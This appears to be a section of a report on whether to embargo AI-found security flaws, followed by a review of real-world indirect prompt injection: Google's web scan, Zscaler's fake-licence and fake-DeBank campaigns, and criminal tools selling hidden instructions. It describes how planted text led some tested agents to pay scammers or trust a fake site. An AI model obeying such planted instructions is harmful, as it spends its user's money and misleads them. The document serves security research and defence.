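In 2026 maintainers of open-source software began to question embargoes for another reason. Researchers were using language models to find ordinary programming flaws, and maintainers were receiving far more reports than before. Jeremy Stanley coordinates vulnerability reports for OpenStack, software for running cloud services. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a message sent to a security mailing list on 28 April, Stanley (2026) admitted being tempted to give up embargoes for flaws found this way, assuming that anyone with the same tools could easily find them.

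Jacob Bachmeyer (2026) agreed in a reply, arguing that if a language model can find a flaw for an honest researcher, it can find the same flaw for a criminal who asks a similar question, so maintainers should treat the flaw as already public. Willy Tarreau (2026), a long-time maintainer of the Linux kernel, went further and argued that embargoes now harm security because users remain exposed while maintainers wait. He merges and releases fixes promptly, leaving unnecessary details out of the public description.

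Embargoes had also become harder to keep. Stanley explained the next day that the volume of private reports was causing accidental leaks, and that developers were asking public AI services to help fix flaws that were supposed to be secret. Handling a report in public would let more people work on it. But colleagues had given him some good reasons to keep embargoes:

- Some AI companies promise business customers that a model will not learn from their prompts.
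- New information takes about six months to get into a public model, which is longer than the 90-day maximum embargo on his projects.
- Searching with a language model costs time and money, so saying that someone else could find the flaw is true of any flaw, given enough of both.

Stanley decided to go on using embargoes, but only where necessary.

The Linux kernel's developers made a firmer rule. Their *Security bugs* tells anyone who found a bug with the help of AI that they "must treat it as public". In the security team's experience, several researchers would report the same bug, often on the same day. On 17 May Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, wrote that bugs found with AI were "pretty much by definition not secret" (quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, 2026). He complained that private reporting made the duplication worse because reporters could not see each other's reports.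 According to Tom's Hardware, maintainers were spending their time sorting duplicates and pointing people to fixes that were weeks old.

The kernel's rule still includes a form of partial release, in which reporters describe the bug publicly but withhold the program that triggers it. Maintainers can request that program privately. For bugs that remain secret, the kernel team will normally withhold a finished fix for no more than seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases. Coopersmith (2026), who works on Oracle's Solaris operating system, noted that the maintainers of several programs that look up internet addresses seemed to share the kernel developers' view.

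A participant posting as ROI AI disagreed, objecting that OpenStack had made public a serious flaw they had reported. They said they would not have reported it had they known it would be published, and claimed that Stanley had not called any of their dozen reports a duplicate. Bachmeyer, who quotes the message, suspected that a language model had written it. The point about discouraging reporters is still fair, since a private report is useful only if somebody sends it. Markus Klyver had argued in an earlier reply to ROI AI (2026) that embargoes cause delay and extra work, and that duplicates at least show how common a problem is.

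This argument applies only partly to language-model applications. Anyone can read the Linux kernel's source code, and any skilled developer can propose a fix. Only Microsoft can change the code of a closed product such as Copilot, so publishing a report on the first day would not bring outside help with the fix. An attacker also can't ask a language model to read code that isn't available.

Rediscovery is still a danger for these products. Several researchers found ways to steal data from Google's Antigravity within about two weeks of one another in November 2025. Automation is also making attacks on agents cheaper. A team at Black Hat 2026 presented a small open model that cost about a hundredth as much as Claude Opus 4.5 and attacked agents successfully 66.1% of the time, compared with 68.2% for Opus.

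It therefore makes sense to treat a class of attack differently from a single instance of it. Indirect prompt injection has been public since February 2023, so an embargo on a new example protects only the details, such as which trusted website an attacker can use. Those details may be worth protecting for the few days or weeks a vendor needs to fix the flaw, but they are unlikely to stay secret for five months, which is how long Microsoft took to fix EchoLeak.

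### What attackers have done so far

The best evidence that attackers are using planted text comes from the public web. In April 2026 Google published the results of scanning Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2–3 billion web pages. Software first looked for phrases common in prompt injections. Most of the matches were false alarms, because many pages discuss prompt injection for teaching or research. Google's Gemini model then judged whether the text was suspicious, and people checked the results.

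Most of the planted text that remained was not dangerous. Some of it was a prank, such as telling an assistant to change its tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries to include extra context or promote their business, and others wanted AI tools to leave their site alone. Google found only a few attempts to steal data. It also found several pages that instructed an assistant to delete the files on its user's computer, but thought these were unlikely to work.

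The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. If that rate continued, the number would roughly triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.04). But Google did not publish the underlying counts, so the increase could have been from 25 pages to 33 or from 25,000 to 33,000.

Google also looked for signs that attackers were copying researchers. It found no significant number of advanced attacks, such as ones using the data-theft prompts researchers published in 2025, and concluded that attackers had not yet adopted this research at scale. This is the most direct evidence available on whether publication helps attackers, and it is reassuring. But Google's search started from common phrases, so it was more likely to find crude attacks than subtle ones. The archive also leaves out most social media, and it contains no private email, shared documents or calendar invitations,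 which researchers have used in many of their most serious attacks.

Other companies have found real attacks, some clearly meant to make money. Forcepoint published its evidence in the same week as Google, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported its first case of text planted to get a fraudulent advertisement past an AI reviewer.

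On 6 July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* on two campaigns described by Zscaler, another security company. One used fake software documentation. Its hidden text told visiting coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence to fix an error, and the visible page made the same demand of human developers. The other imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told AI systems that the imitation was the official site.

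Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports tests of 26 models on both sites. Four paid for the fake licence: two versions of Meta's Llama, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These agents had a payment tool and no spending limit, because Zscaler wanted to measure the worst case. Two models accepted the false DeBank site, GPT-5.4 when it saw the site alongside other sources and Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it saw the site alone. No model was fooled when it also had the real site for comparison.

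There is no proof that the licence scam fooled an agent outside the laboratory. SC Media points out that the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but none for the amount the site requested. Zscaler thinks the wallet may have served earlier scams. The site also took card payments, which would not appear in the wallet, so some agents may have paid without outsiders knowing.

Criminals are also selling attack tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* (July 2026) describes advertisements on closed criminal forums for programs that put hidden instructions into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. Proofpoint, which sells email security, calls the methods experimental and doubts whether an agent would read the hidden text in one of the PDF files. News reports from August onwards about criminal tools drew on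 the same research, so they do not add separate evidence. One of them, Underhill's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), notes that Proofpoint had not established that these attacks were widely used.

Criminals have had plenty of time to copy researchers. Greshake's group used text too small for people to see in its demonstration on Bing Chat in early 2023, more than three years before Zscaler reported the two campaigns. Proofpoint suggests that criminals had little reason to change methods because deceiving people still works well. Google adds that AI systems were once unreliable at carrying out malicious instructions. Both explanations imply that future delays may be shorter, since agents can now do more and have access to more money and data. A detailed publication that did little harm in 2023 might do more if it came out today.

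### Why the timing does not settle the cause

None of these reports on real attacks says an attacker learned a method from a particular paper, post or talk. Proofpoint comes closest, noting that researchers had predicted criminals would hide instructions in text the same colour as the background and confirming that criminals are now testing this. But website owners were hiding text from people to influence search engines long before language models existed, and criminals had used calendar invitations for phishing before anyone sold a tool for planting instructions in them. Attackers could have combined these old tricks with AI assistants without reading any research.

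The 32% increase Google reported is even harder to attribute. More people were using agents, so planted text had more potential victims. The size of the archive may also matter, because a snapshot of 3 billion pages could contain 50% more malicious pages than one of 2 billion even if the web had not changed. Google does not say whether it adjusted for this. Researchers had also been publishing attacks steadily since 2022, so there was no recent period without publication to compare with.

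Publication can also increase the number of recorded attacks without increasing the number of attackers. Once a method has a name, defenders start looking for it and find cases they would have missed before. Some records also count the research itself as an attack. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), a partly AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, calls Zenity's attack a proof of concept but still treats the WhatsApp messages in the demonstration as harm to users.

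The clearest case of people copying a published attack is still the hijacking of a Twitter bot within days of Goodside's posts in September 2022. The theft of Cline's publishing token is a weaker example, because Khan had seen signs of an intrusion before he published.

Better evidence of copying would be details that an attacker is unlikely to have invented independently, such as a distinctive phrase or an error in a researcher's published example. If these first appeared in real attacks soon after publication, the attackers probably copied them. Vendors could look for them in the emails and documents their assistants process, which outside researchers cannot see.
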